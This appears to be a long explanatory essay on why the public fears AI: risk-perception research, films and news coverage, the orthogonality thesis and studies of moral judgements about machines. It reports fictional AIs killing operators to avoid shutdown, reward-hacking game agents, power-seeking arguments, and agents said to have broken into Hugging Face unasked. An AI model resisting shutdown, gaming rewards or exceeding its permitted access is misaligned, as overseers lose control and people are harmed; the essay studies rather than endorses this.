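The American psychologist Paul Slovic spent decades studying why people fear some hazards far more than others. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), he, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked three lay groups and a group of risk experts to rate 30 activities and technologies for risk. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. The experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth.

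The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while lay ratings followed it only moderately. Lay people expected few deaths from nuclear power in an average year, so overestimates of its usual death toll don't explain the difference. But nearly 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year.

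Slovic and his colleagues then had the groups rate each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily and whether it kills many at once. Some qualities rose and fell together. Hazards that people chose, for instance, usually also seemed familiar and controllable. A statistical technique called factor analysis reduced the nine qualities to two. In *Perception of risk* (1987) Slovic mapped 81 hazards this way and described the two dimensions:

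- *Dread* is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk.
- *Unknown* is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to show its effects, and poorly understood by the people exposed or by science.

A simple version of the theory predicts the average perceived risk *R* of a hazard *j* from its average scores *D* for dread and *U* for unknown:

*R*ⱼ = *a* + *bD*ⱼ + *cU*ⱼ + error

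Slovic found that dread was the most important factor in how people perceived risk. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every quality in the 1979 study. Cars scored at the other extreme, although they kill far more people. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 account of Slovic's work, notes that cars evoked few of the same concerns. Superintelligence ought to resemble nuclear power on these qualities. In the table below, the last column is inferred from the five-step argument, and the other two reflect lay ratings.

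| | Cars | Nuclear power | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people choose the risk? | Mostly | No | No |
| Can those exposed control it? | Partly | No | No |
| How many could die at once? | A few | Thousands or more | Everyone |
| How familiar is it? | Very | Little | It does not exist yet |

An ordinary chatbot belongs near the bottom of Slovic's map, because people choose to use it, can close the window, and see what it does straight away. Since "AI" also covers something near the top of the map, a pollster who asks about "AI" cannot be sure which of the two a respondent has in mind. This could be one reason heavy users seem to worry less in surveys.

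Psychologists have measured these qualities for AI as a whole rather than for superintelligence. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, vaccination and nuclear energy, using nine questions much like the original ones. The answers predicted 81.8% of the variation in how risky people found the items. The results supported dread as a dimension but not the second dimension, because ratings of how new or unknown a risk was correlated with dread at least as strongly as with each other. If that applies to superintelligence, its strangeness is not a separate source of fear, and its power to kill everyone matters more.

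Hussain and colleagues could also predict 74.9% of the variation from word associations alone, meaning what comes to mind when people hear a word like "vaccination". This result is consistent with films and news changing the perceived risk of AI by changing what people associate with it. The study does not test that, and people might equally associate AI with frightening words because they already fear it.

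The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, a long-standing critic of the theory, argued in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that it leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. This is compatible with the 81.8% because the two findings concern different kinds of variation. Hussain and colleagues predicted the average rating of each hazard, and averaging removes the disagreements between people. Sjöberg studied why one person fears a hazard more than another does, and found that the usual qualities explained roughly a fifth to a quarter of that variation. He thought that a sense of tampering with nature predicted fear better than newness did. Slovic's map can therefore help explain why the public fears superintelligence more than cars, but it is much less useful for explaining why some people fear superintelligence and others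 don't.

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to judge 71 statements about what AI might do in future. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, perceived risk and benefit together explained over 96% of the variation in overall value, and benefit counted for more. Perceived likelihood did not significantly predict overall value. The same caution applies here, because the 96% also describes averages, in this case the average ratings for each statement.

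How bad it would be to lose a war to machines does not depend on how probable it is, so the Germans may have answered sensibly, and the result on likelihood does not prove that people ignore probability. Better evidence comes from a 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss. When the threat was losing $20, the typical offer rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at 99%. When it was a painful electric shock, the offer rose only from $7 to $10. If dread of AI works the same way, telling people that the chance of extinction is 1% rather than 20% may change their fear very little.

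### Stories and pictures

The idea of machines destroying their makers is older than the computer. In *R.U.R.*, a play of 1920 that introduced the word "robot", the Czech writer Karel Čapek had artificial workers rebel and kill every human but one. Cave and Dihal, who led much of the research on such stories at Cambridge, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for a paper in 2019. They sorted the recurring themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

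| Hope | Matching fear | A typical plot |
|---|---|---|
| A much longer life | Losing one's humanity | A man copies his mind into a machine and is no longer himself |
| A life without work | Becoming useless | Machines do everything while people grow fat and idle |
| Machines that grant every wish | People no longer needing each other | A lonely man falls in love with his operating system |
| Power over others | The machines turning on their makers | An army gives a computer control of its missiles |

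Cave and Dihal argued that control links each pair, because people get what they hoped for as long as they control the machine and what they feared once they lose control. In their British survey with Coughlan, which described all eight outcomes, respondents were more excited than concerned about only two, the hopes for an easier life and a longer one. Respondents also felt they had no say over how AI developed, and some blamed the power of companies or governments. The fear of powerful people that Quinnipiac measured in 2026 was therefore already present in Britain several years before ChatGPT.

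The Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Cave and Dihal worked, held a series of workshops on AI narratives and published their conclusions in 2018. They found that popular stories exaggerate AI's abilities and dangers and nearly always give it a human shape. A body makes the machine easier to film and hate. The organisers feared that such stories could lead people to worry about robot uprisings at the expense of problems such as biased software.

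The films partly resemble the researchers' argument, however. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL kills most of the crew when they plan to disconnect him, and explains that the mission is too important to let them endanger it. This matches step four of the argument almost exactly. In the *Terminator* films, the military computer Skynet also attacks when its operators try to shut it down. Čapek's robots, by contrast, resent their masters, and the researchers' argument does not depend on resentment.

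The biggest difference is the ending. An astronaut disconnects HAL, and human fighters hold out against Skynet, because audiences want a villain they can see and heroes who stand a chance. According to step five, people would probably lose, perhaps before they noticed a fight. Someone whose idea of AI comes from films might accept that machines could turn on us and still expect us to win.

Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, interviewed 25 academics from computing, literature, education and other fields about the AI stories that the public does and does not hear. The academics thought the common stories were polarised, presenting AI either as a magical cure for the world's problems or as a threat, such as a superintelligence that takes over or a robot that takes your job. They thought there were too few stories about ordinary uses, such as gardening,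 cleaning and caring for the elderly, and about what people want from AI. One of them called this a "story crisis".

Chubb and colleagues collected experts' impressions of public stories and did not examine the stories themselves. Their questions assumed that some stories dominated, so the agreement among participants is less striking than it looks. Since the interviews took place in the summer of 2020, many people have acquired everyday stories of their own about AI that drafts letters or does homework, but the fear has still grown.

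News sites have long tended to illustrate articles about AI software with humanoid robots, glowing blue brains or the Terminator's skull. Cave and Dihal pointed out in 2020 that the robots are usually made of white plastic and often have the features and voices of white people. In 2021, a group of researchers, journalists and artists started Better Images of AI to offer editors alternatives, such as pictures of the data centres and workers behind the systems. Sound may matter too. Chubb and colleagues mention that documentaries and feature films often present AI with eerie music, which suggests an uprising or hidden manipulation. Researchers have documented such images far better than they have measured their effects on viewers.

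### What the news has covered

Researchers use *content analysis* to learn what newspapers publish about AI. They collect articles by date and keyword, write a list of categories, and have people or software assign each article, paragraph or sentence to one. If two people categorize the same articles separately and usually agree, the categories are clear enough to trust.

Before ChatGPT, extinction was a minor theme in news coverage of AI. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz collected 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, up to 2016, and paid online workers to rate paragraphs that mentioned AI. The paragraphs were consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI became more common in the later years. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 British articles from the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about new products,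 company announcements and other industry initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk.

News coverage of AI grew tenfold after ChatGPT's launch. Journalists also quoted experts and politicians more, and connected AI with danger more often. Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund found this by using software to analyse more than 49,000 sentences from 5,846 articles published in the six months before and after the launch. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins read 671 British headlines from January to May 2023 and grouped them by theme. The largest theme was "impending danger", a broad category that included threats to jobs and schools as well as to humanity.

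The widest comparison of how much news coverage of AI's harms concerns existential risk is a 2025 study by Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos, who analysed coverage in 27 countries. They distinguished six kinds of risk. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. So even after ChatGPT's release, most news about AI's dangers was about something other than extinction.

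On Twitter, by contrast, people who linked AI with risk mostly meant existential risk, according to Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman's study of posts from 2007 to 2018. The topic became popular only from the last quarter of 2014. No disaster had happened, but Hawking and Musk had begun to speak publicly about the danger, and Neri and Cozman credit such well-known figures with starting the fear. Twitter users were hardly typical of the public, and the posts that spread widely were probably the more dramatic ones.

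### Do films and news cause the fear?

Content analysis can show what people could have read, but not whether they read it or how they interpreted it. To find out, researchers compare people who have seen many films or news reports about AI with people who have seen few.

The usual theory is *cultivation*, which George Gerbner developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the world on screen, for example by overestimating how much violent crime there is. In 1997, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined two decades of studies of this effect and found an average correlation of 0.09 between viewing and such beliefs. Viewing could therefore account for less than 1% of the differences in these beliefs between people (0.09 squared is 0.0081).

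Studies disagree on whether familiarity with fictional robots goes with more or less fear of real ones. Shyam Sundar, Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung asked 379 older Americans, whose average age was 66, which robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who remembered more robots were less anxious about real ones, especially if they had felt sympathy for the robots they remembered. Aike Horstmann and Nicole Krämer's online study of 433 people came closer to the popular theory. Those who knew more fictional robots that they disliked were more likely to expect robots to become a threat.

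The two results are compatible if the kind of robot people have seen matters more than the number, since some fictional robots, such as R2-D2 and WALL-E, are lovable. A 2018 study by Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter supports this reading. They found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Reminding people of the films before asking about the weapons strengthened the link among those who had watched the most.

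Most of this evidence has the same weakness, which is that people choose what to watch. Fans of science fiction may have liked technology before they saw a single film, and people who already fear machines may remember the Terminator better than R2-D2. Defenders of cultivation theory often point out that such studies could also miss a real effect. Almost everybody in an English-speaking country knows the killer-robot plot, even without having seen the films. If fiction frightened everyone equally, comparing heavy viewers with light ones would not reveal the effect.

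Comparing countries partly avoids this problem, since their popular stories differ. Commentators often say that the Japanese like robots because they grew up with friendly ones such as Astro Boy, while Americans grew up with the Terminator. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested attitudes to robots among 467 people in seven countries in 2007. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. About half the participants belonged to online communities for owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample doesn't represent whole nations well. The results are still evidence against a simple link between a country's films and its people's fears.

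Experiments avoid the problem of people choosing their own media by randomly assigning what they see. *Between AI fear and digital agency* reports that viewing AI-generated political content made participants see greater risks, especially if they knew little about AI. But the risk was misinformation, and participants had just seen the kind of content they were judging, so the result can't simply be extended to extinction. In more relevant experiments with headlines, summarised by DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, people remained more concerned about immediate harms even after reading dramatic warnings.

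Little of this research explains how people come to fear AI. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular tasks, identifies familiarity, trust and privacy as important influences, but notes a lack of systematic research on how the perceptions form. There is even less research on how people form perceptions of superintelligence, which nobody has used.

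*The Terminator* cannot by itself explain the recent rise in the share of Americans who name AI as a cause of extinction, because it came out in 1984 and most Americans had known its plot for decades before the rise. News coverage, public warnings, better AI and the escaped agents did change the situation during those years, and any of them could have contributed. Fiction may instead have given people a ready picture of the danger when the news arrived. If so, many of them would picture a robot even when the expert on the news meant something else.

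## Do people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral?

On average they do, at least in Britain. In nine experiments from 2026, people who learned that an AI was highly intelligent rated it as more moral. They expected it to care more about others, not just to understand right and wrong better. This belief conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, which is step three of the argument for loss of control. But it did not reliably make people see the AI as less dangerous.

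### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which people mostly want for what it buys. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, nearly every point would be a possible agent.

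Bostrom's main argument is that planning can serve any goal. Software that finds the quickest route for a van full of vaccines would work just as well for a van full of stolen televisions. So a superintelligence could have the goal of counting the grains of sand on an island, or of making as many paperclips as possible. If these goals sound absurd, it may be because people have only met human minds. Bostrom writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different but had nearly identical brains. Evolution also gave them the same basic concerns, such as food, injury and reputation, which an artificial mind need not share.

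One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is right and then want to do it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, which would answer the objection. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them. It might also be very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs, or its mind might contain nothing like human beliefs and desires.

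Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. Whether a superintelligence would have bad goals depends on how people build it. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom writes that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like values. This claim is about likelihood, so it needs separate evidence.

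Later writers have disagreed about how much follows from the weak form. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before release that a new system will not seek power.

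*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more sceptical that catastrophic goals are likely rather than just possible. Researchers have seen AI systems learn the wrong goal, such as collecting keys when they should have been opening chests. But many of these systems were very simple, none of the errors came close to a catastrophic goal, and any current language model could explain why collecting the keys is a mistake. The last point is weaker than the other two, because a model that can explain what people want does not necessarily share that goal.

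### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly. In 2018, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström set out a modern version of this idea as an objection to fears about superintelligence. It combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If people can know the moral truths, a superintelligence presumably would too, and by internalism it would be motivated to act on them.

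Philosophers take both realism and internalism seriously. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward realism. For internalism the figure was 41%, slightly below the 45% for the opposing view. Realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who accept both views may be well below 41%.

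*The domain of orthogonality* argues that much of Bostrom's graph would be empty if moral truths motivate by themselves. Bostrom answers that an agent could be a superb planner and still lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral truths. This keeps the orthogonality thesis true partly by defining "intelligence" narrowly. The narrow definition is the relevant one for anyone worried about survival, since a superb planner could be dangerous whether or not it is wise.

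Leonard Dung, a German philosopher, argues that even if strong internalism is true, it doesn't show that a superintelligence would act morally. He imagines an amoralist, perhaps a professor of ethics, who writes excellent papers about right and wrong but feels no urge to do right. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but deny that their statements are genuine moral judgements. A superintelligence could therefore say that killing is wrong and still turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that its statement was not a genuine moral judgement.

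A different objection comes from the American philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethical considerations may have a common root, so that nobody could remove the second ability without damaging the first. As evidence he mentions research on psychopaths, who are less like the cool masterminds of fiction than people think. They tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. Railton accepts that clever schemers can do well by exploiting other people's trust. But he doubts that they could build a community that is good at gaining knowledge, which he thinks is closer to what AI research is aiming for. (A machine that can read everything humans have published might not need to build one.)

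Dung replies that the thesis concerns goals, not moral ability. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might understand ethics better than anyone and still have no reason to change its goal, since changing it would mean fewer paperclips. Dung compares it to a football player who wants his team to win and so has a reason to avoid anything that would make him support the other side. Humans sometimes revise their deepest goals, but Dung points out that they don't revise basic drives such as breathing and eating, and a machine's goal might be like those.

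This answer is convincing for a machine whose only goal is already to make paperclips, but Railton's suggestion is partly about how a machine would come to have its goals. By responding to ethical considerations, he means acting on them as well as noticing them. Dung's better answer is about training. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward for the system to earn, and the same methods work for nearly any reward, including silly ones. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because doing so scored points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle the whole range of real-world tasks from an arbitrary reward. If it could not, general intelligence would limit the goals a system could have.

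In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb writers' values along with their knowledge as they learn to continue human writing. In his view, a model planning a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because hardly any text suggests doing so. Heylighen also argues that a mind with only one goal would be much too slow. If an answer has 500 words and each could be any of 10,000, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers, too many to check against the goal. Values make thinking feasible by excluding nearly all of these answers in advance.

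But a machine with a strange goal could take the same shortcuts. It could use what it had learned from human writing about which plans usually work without caring about the people who wrote it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also took a harmful step that nobody had asked for. Plenty of human writing is about hacking, so learning from it does not reliably prevent such steps.

There is better evidence that larger models *judge* more as people do. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on life-and-death dilemmas and measured how far their choices were from human preferences. The distance *D* shrank as model size *S* grew:

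*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

By this formula, a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to human choices. Size explained half of the variation between models. The result concerns judgements, so it is compatible with Dung's view that a machine could know what people consider right without caring about it.

### What people infer from intelligence

The British psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett studied what people unfamiliar with this philosophy assume. Their paper, *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026), reports nine studies with 3,895 participants in total, though the sizes listed for the separate studies add up to 3,913. They pre-registered all nine, recording their plans beforehand so that they could not quietly pick the analysis that gave the result they wanted.

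Four of the studies were pilots. In one, people who read an expert's optimistic forecast of AI's intelligence expected future AI to be more moral, trustworthy and dangerous than did people who read a pessimistic one. Another pilot described an AI that was good or bad at vaccine research. Being good at vaccine research involves both intelligence and doing good, so the later studies described intelligence in general terms.

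In Study 1a, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had tested Tom or OmegaAI and found either extremely high or very low intelligence, while others read the same about morality. Everyone then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be, on scales from 1 to 7. Study 1b used a before-and-after design in which Tom or OmegaAI started very low in one trait, and then a pill (for Tom) or a breakthrough in machine learning (for OmegaAI) raised it drastically.

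Because "moral" could mean knowing the rules or caring about them, Studies 2a, 2b and 3 measured both *moral competence* (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining judgements) and *moral motivation* (concern to avoid harm, willingness to help, and fairness). Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. In Study 3, participants used sliders to rate directly how much the increase in intelligence would change each trait.

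The table gives two measures of effect size. Partial eta squared (*η*²) is the share of the variation in ratings that the description accounts for, excluding variation due to other factors in the design. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means, measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

| Study | Participants | How higher intelligence changed moral ratings | Danger from OmegaAI |
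|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | Higher for Tom and OmegaAI together, *η*² = 0.11 | No effect |
| 1b | 739 | OmegaAI up about 1.1 points, Tom up 0.2 | Did not fall |
| 2a | 353 | Tom and OmegaAI together: competence *η*² = 0.50, motivation *η*² = 0.16 | No effect |
| 2b | 362 | Motivation: OmegaAI *d* = 1.07, Tom *d* = 0.56 | Slightly lower, *d* = −0.17 |
| 3 | 365 | OmegaAI: competence *d* = 1.25, motivation *d* = 0.92 | Higher, *d* = 0.46 |

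Participants expected intelligence to improve competence most, which is reasonable because understanding a moral rule takes some intelligence. The rise in motivation is more surprising. Participants had heard only that OmegaAI had become better at achieving its goals, whatever they were, but they expected it to become more caring too.

People also inferred intelligence from morality. In Study 1a, those who read about high morality gave higher intelligence ratings (*η*² = 0.15), and participants rated Tom as particularly unintelligent when he was immoral. In Study 1b, the increase in morality raised Tom's intelligence rating by 0.55 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.0.

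This makes the results look like a *halo effect*, in which one good trait improves people's opinion of all the others. Myers and Everett argue that a halo cannot be the whole explanation, partly because morality raised intelligence ratings more than intelligence raised morality ratings. The difference was clear for Tom, but the two increases were about equal for OmegaAI. The gap between competence and motivation supports their argument better, because a simple halo would have raised both equally.

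A smarter OmegaAI also seemed more trustworthy. In Study 2b its trust rating rose by about two points on the seven-point scale, while Tom's hardly changed. The effect on perceived danger was much less consistent. Across the nine studies, greater intelligence made the AI seem more dangerous in four and less dangerous in two. Participants in Study 3 expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These judgments are compatible, since a person can trust a surgeon's intentions and still know how much harm a slip would do. Myers and Everett think that capability adds to the fear while presumed good intentions reduce it.

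That could help explain how the public can assume smarter machines are more moral and still worry about them. It also means the assumption may be reducing their fear, so people who came to accept the orthogonality thesis might become more afraid. None of the nine studies tested this.

The studies have several limits. Participants were recruited online and were nearly all British, and they rated imaginary characters they knew almost nothing about. In the before-and-after studies, they answered the same questions twice with one fact changed in between, which may have suggested that their answers should change. The fairness item was partly about being unbiased and impartial, and people may think a clever machine is both without thinking it cares about anyone.

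OmegaAI often began with very low intelligence, and a machine that barely works can hardly have moral concerns. A rise in its moral ratings from that starting point does not show that people expect a superintelligence to be more moral than today's chatbots. Two pilot studies come closer to showing this because they began with an AI comparable to current models, and extra intelligence still raised the moral ratings. Participants might also have assumed that responsible developers had built OmegaAI, though the story attributed the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone.

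The assumption that more intelligent machines are more moral may be right about today's systems, as Takemoto's results suggest. Myers and Everett attribute that pattern largely to deliberate safety training, and warn that people who credit intelligence instead may see less need to fund the training. If safety training declined as a result, the assumption would be more likely to be false.

### Why the inference comes naturally

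When people meet a stranger, they need to know whether the stranger means well and whether he or she can act on those intentions. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, call these two judgements warmth and competence, and argue that they matter in all social life because they once helped people survive. According to *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, people judge AI agents on the same two dimensions.

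In-Mind's *Social Judgment* explains that someone who thinks an individual is warm tends to think them competent as well, whereas people often assume that a whole group is either warm or competent but not both. OmegaAI was a named individual, which may have encouraged this halo effect. However, participants in the pilot with the expert forecasts, who read about AI in general, also linked intelligence with morality.

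Among humans, the actual link between intelligence and goodness is weak. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. A larger analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, drew on 143 studies and found much the same. The website Clearer Thinking reports that the correlations in the two analyses ranged from −0.06 to 0.08.

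Studies of kindness give slightly more favourable results for intelligent people. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* summarises several that link intelligence to giving and trust. In one, students at American colleges played a game in which they could cooperate or cheat. Cooperation was 5 to 8% higher for every additional 100 points in a college's average admission-test score.

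Dung recounts an example from the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of those who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis.

Even if intelligence and morality were strongly linked in humans, the link might not hold for machines. Intelligent people usually grew up depending on others, and they know that neighbours and colleagues can punish them for cheating. Intelligence may make them kinder by helping them see that kindness benefits them. A superintelligence that people could neither help nor punish would not have this reason to be kind. Its training might still make it kind, but its intelligence would not be the cause.

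### Wicked, indifferent or wise

Popular debate contains three main pictures of what a superintelligence would be like, and each rests on a different assumption about intelligence and goodness.

The wicked machine hates people or wants to rule them. In Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), a military supercomputer has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. People who picture AI this way assume that a powerful mind will also have human passions such as resentment and ambition. They fear enslavement and cruelty, which the other two pictures don't lead people to fear. They may also feel too safe, because someone watching for malice may see no danger in a polite, helpful machine. Myers and Everett suspect that people find it less natural to imagine cruelty in an AI than in a human. If so, few of their participants would have had Ellison's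 computer in mind.

The indifferent machine destroys people because they are in its way, much as builders drain a marsh without any malice toward the frogs. Bostrom's paperclip maker is the standard example, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known popular version. This picture rests on the orthogonality thesis, but it also needs the stronger claim that developers are likely to end up with such a machine. It replaces the fear of a hateful machine with a fear of machines whose goals sound harmless, and that fear grows with the machines' intelligence.

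In one picture of superintelligence, the wise machine, being intelligent makes a machine good. In 2008 Mark Waser, an AI researcher, argued that with only mild constraints AI systems would converge on certain moral principles. Elon Musk made a looser argument in a 2023 television interview, saying that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans because they are interesting. But interest does not guarantee good treatment, since biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. If this picture is right, people need not fear losing control to a superintelligence, and should worry more about a less intelligent machine or an obedient one in the wrong hands. But a wise machine might also judge humanity harshly. Dung notes that it could cause our extinction if that were the morally best outcome, and that in that case we probably ought not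 to resist.

Heylighen rejects both the wicked and the indifferent machine but does not fully accept the wise one. He thinks language models have no goals of their own, so the remaining danger is that they badly apply the values they have learned. The views of participants in Study 3 also do not fully match any of these three types. They expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to care more about people, as a wise machine would, but also to be more dangerous.

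## How does describing machines as moral agents change attitudes to them?

When people believe that a machine plans and acts for itself, they judge it more as they would a human, and in some experiments they also find it more threatening. Describing a machine as human-like has a less consistent effect on trust. Most of the evidence comes from stories about runaway trains, surgery and drones, so it applies to superintelligence only by analogy.

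### Should a machine decide who dies?

People can expect an intelligent machine to be moral and still not want it to make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of this reluctance in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. In the first, Americans and Canadians read that either a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, and rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations. For parole decisions, a committee scored 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80.

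Participants might simply have expected the machine to choose badly, so Bigman and Gray also told people how the decision turned out. In one story, a boy needs spinal surgery that has a 5% chance of killing him. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate, and the boy dies. Participants rated the doctor's role at 2.81 and the computer's at 1.91. The gap remained in later studies where the decision turned out well.

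The story described the doctor as compassionate and the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which may have widened the gap. But the parole study gave no such descriptions, and its gap was as wide as the one for driving.

Experience with self-driving vehicles does not seem to remove people's reluctance to let AI make driving decisions. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) found that participants still preferred human drivers to AI as decision-makers. In the first of its two experiments, more than half of the 254 participants said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles.

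Bigman and Gray explain the reluctance by *mind perception*, the degree to which people credit an entity with thinking, intending and feeling. Earlier research had found that it has two main dimensions, *agency* (the capacity to reason, plan and carry out intentions) and *experience* (the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and joy). CompNet scored 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the parole committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. Statistically, the machines' lower ratings accounted for part of the reluctance in the parole study and most of it in the surgery study.

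That analysis can't show that people are reluctant to let a machine decide because it lacks a mind, since people who dislike a machine for some other reason may also rate its mind lower. A better test is to change the machine and see whether people become more willing to let it decide. When Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling, people were no less reluctant. They were less reluctant when the machine could only give advice. Greater expertise also reduced their reluctance, but only when the description made the machine's advantage very obvious. So a lack of feeling is probably not the main reason.

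### The repairman and the robot

In 2015 the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published the first comparison of how people judge a human and a robot in the same moral dilemma. In the scenario, either a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train that will kill the four miners on board. The repairman or robot can divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Diverting it is the *utilitarian* choice, the one with the best overall result. Leaving it alone is the *deontological* choice, which follows a rule, in this case against killing an innocent person, even when breaking the rule would save more lives.

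Participants found it more acceptable for the robot than for the repairman to divert the train, and far fewer said the robot was wrong to do it. They blamed the repairman much more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally for either choice. In three further studies, Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing. Participants may have forgiven the repairman because he could not bring himself to kill a man, but thought the robot had no such excuse for letting four people die.

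In an earlier experiment with Japanese students, Takanori Komatsu instead found that neither the choice nor the kind of agent affected how wrong the action seemed. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) later compared Japan with the United States and found that people in both countries blamed robots more for failing to intervene, so the earlier result no longer looked like a cultural difference.

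In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave 195 undergraduates a similar story about either a railway worker or an AI program. On a 100-point scale, students blamed the AI more (44 to 32), whichever option it took. Another 194 students read a version in which saving five people meant pushing someone off a footbridge. They judged pushing much worse than doing nothing, but judged the human and the AI alike on how moral, permissible or wrong it was.

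| Study | Judgement of the human | Judgement of the robot or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malle and colleagues, 2015 | More blame for diverting the train | Nearly equal blame for both choices |
| Malle and Scheutz | More blame for diverting the train | More blame for doing nothing |
| Komatsu's earlier study | Both choices equally wrong | The same as for the human |
| Zhang and colleagues, side track | Equal blame for both choices | Equal blame for both choices, but more than the human |
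| Zhang and colleagues, footbridge | Pushing more wrong | The same as for the human |

Some of these conflicts arise because the studies asked different questions. Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should make the decision at all, while Malle's team asked about the choice it made. A patient can object to having a trainee surgeon and still expect the trainee to follow the textbook during the operation.

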